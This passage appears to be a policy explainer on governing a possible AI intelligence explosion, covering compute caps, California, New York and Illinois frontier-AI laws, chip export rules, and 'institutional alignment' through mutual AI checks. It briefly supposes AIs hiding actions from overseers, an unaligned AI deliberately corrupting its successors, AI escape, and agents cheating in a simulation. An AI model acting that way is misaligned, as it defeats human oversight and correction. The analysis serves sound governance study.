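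Better software gradually makes a fixed cap on training compute less effective. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^28 operations to train today will fit under the 10^27 limit in about two years. During a software intelligence explosion, the same gain could take weeks or months, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

If only one country slows down, its developers may fall behind. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare international agreements on the pace of progress, and to develop tools to check compliance before anybody needs them. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends a fully verifiable data centre, government research on verification, and ways for American intelligence agencies to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation.

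These preparations may prove unnecessary. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is far from certain. But building the ability to pause requires giving up much less than pausing does, and that ability would be very hard to build during an explosion. All of these measures would be weaker against an AI that could hide its actions from the people and tools overseeing it.

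### What existing laws reach

Laws that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover an explosion driven by models it uses only internally. California and New York have partly fixed this.

| Rule | Takes effect | Does it cover models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, through a public safety framework and confidential summaries to the state |
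| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes, in much the same way |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The audits could, depending on their scope |
| US rule on remote use of chips | November 2026 | Indirectly, because it restricts chips whether or not a company releases its models |

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. The framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. However,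 companies may redact trade secrets, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

A company must report separately on each new model only before making it available to others, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). For internal models, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its own risk assessment every three months. A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that an amendment removed these assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for a leading AI company.

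New York's rules are similar. Pozza, Scott and White's *The RAISE Act* (2026) lists risk from internal use among the subjects a developer's framework must cover, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the same quarterly summaries. The law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so a model built and used entirely in California could fall outside it.

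These laws would give officials some warning, but they have gaps. Their duties are mostly to write, publish and report, so a developer doesn't need permission to train a model or use it for AI research. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a threat of deaths, injuries or damage, so speeding up research doesn't count in itself. If AI progress sped up tenfold, each quarterly summary would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

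The laws could also miss a company that sells very little. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that both states count a frontier developer as "large" only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that lived on investors' money and used its models only for its own research might fall below that line and not have to send the summaries. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Better software will weaken that threshold, as it would a fixed cap.

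Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could examine models the company never releases, if the terms of the audit include them. But the audits may start a little late. They begin in 2028, and Stan reports that, by some tentative extrapolations in Chan and colleagues' paper, AI will be carrying out months-long research projects by the middle of that year.

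Since 19 November 2026, the federal chip rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, Morrison Foerster reports. Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to get around the limits on importing chips. If they can no longer rent enough chips there, their training runs could take longer, which would lengthen generation time as a mandatory lag would. But the rule targets Chinese companies, and an American developer can still use as many of its own chips as it likes for automated research.

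### Rules for a society of agents

Evans and colleagues think that fear of a single runaway mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They would rather focus on *institutional alignment*, making AI safe through roles, rules and mutual checks. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by having people rate its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents.

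Their model is the courtroom, which works because everybody knows what the judge, attorneys and jury are each required to do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, one AI agent might propose a change to an AI model while others test it, argue against it and decide whether to accept it. The arrangement doesn't depend on every agent having a good character, as long as each does its job and the others can stop it when it doesn't.

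Evans and colleagues propose that governments run their own AIs to check the AIs used by companies and other branches of government. A labour department's AI could test a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could review a risk assessment from the executive branch. People would keep some of the roles. Evans and colleagues take the principle from the American founders, who designed each branch of government to check the others.

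Institutional alignment works well against an AI that behaves badly on its own. The simulated conference described earlier, in which some agents reported cheating but had no power to stop it, suggests that such rules need enforcement. Institutional alignment is weaker against mistakes that the agents share, as copies of one model tend to. So it matters which agents fill the roles, and a government would do better to audit a company's AI with a model from a different developer.

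It is also unclear who would set up these institutions inside a company. A developer can assign roles to its own agents and remove those roles when they slow its research, so outside auditors or laws would have to keep the checks in place.

### Different dangers

When an AI builds its successor, it can pass on its flaws. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. Flaws can also arise by accident. If each round of self-improvement has a 1 percent chance of adding a flaw that all later rounds inherit, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one after 50 rounds. At today's pace, 50 rounds of training would take many years, so people would have time to look for flaws between rounds, but they might not have that time in an intelligence explosion.

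A workforce of copies has the same problem, because the copies build the next model. It is also less protected against a flaw in the current model. If a million different AIs each had an independent 1 percent chance of a dangerous flaw, about 10,000 would have it, and the other 990,000 could watch for trouble. With a million copies of one AI, there is a 99 percent chance that none has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that they all do. But if someone discovers the flaw, the company can repair every copy at once.

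Groups can also cause harm that no member intends. If many trading agents have instructions to sell when prices fall sharply, one large sale could set off the rest and crash the market, even though every agent did as its owner asked. An intelligence explosion could begin in a similar way. In the earlier example, two companies that learn from each other were above the threshold only when taken together, so each could honestly pass an inspection. To see the danger, a regulator would have to know how much each company gains from the other's discoveries, which none of the fourteen metrics measures.

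The risk that one firm gains too much power is greatest under the single-system and workforce views. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict. Power could also become more concentrated within the firm. The head of an AI company now needs many researchers, who can object, resign or report what they have seen. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if AI replaces most of them, a handful of people could make the most important decisions with few checks. SB 53's whistleblower protections would also be less useful in a company with hardly any employees.

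Some measures reduce one of these dangers and increase another. An isolated network makes it harder for an AI to escape, but also for outsiders to see what is happening inside. A rule that slows a company's rivals may leave that company with more power.

A collective would be harder to stop than a company. It has no chief executive to order a halt, and any member that stops loses ground to those that continue. Its members may also live in countries whose governments don't trust each other. These obstacles matter less while the best models need enormous data centres, which only a few companies have. As software becomes more efficient, more developers will be able to take part, many of them too small for current laws to cover.

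A collective may also be safer. If no developer is far ahead, the others can resist one that behaves badly and compare its AI with their own. A flaw in one model is less likely to affect everything at once. Discoveries that developers share are easier for outsiders to study.

A collective would be safer against some kinds of problem than others. Its members have good reason to shut out an agent that cheats them, and they can do so without everyone's agreement. They would find it much harder to slow down together, because each gains by carrying on while the others stop.
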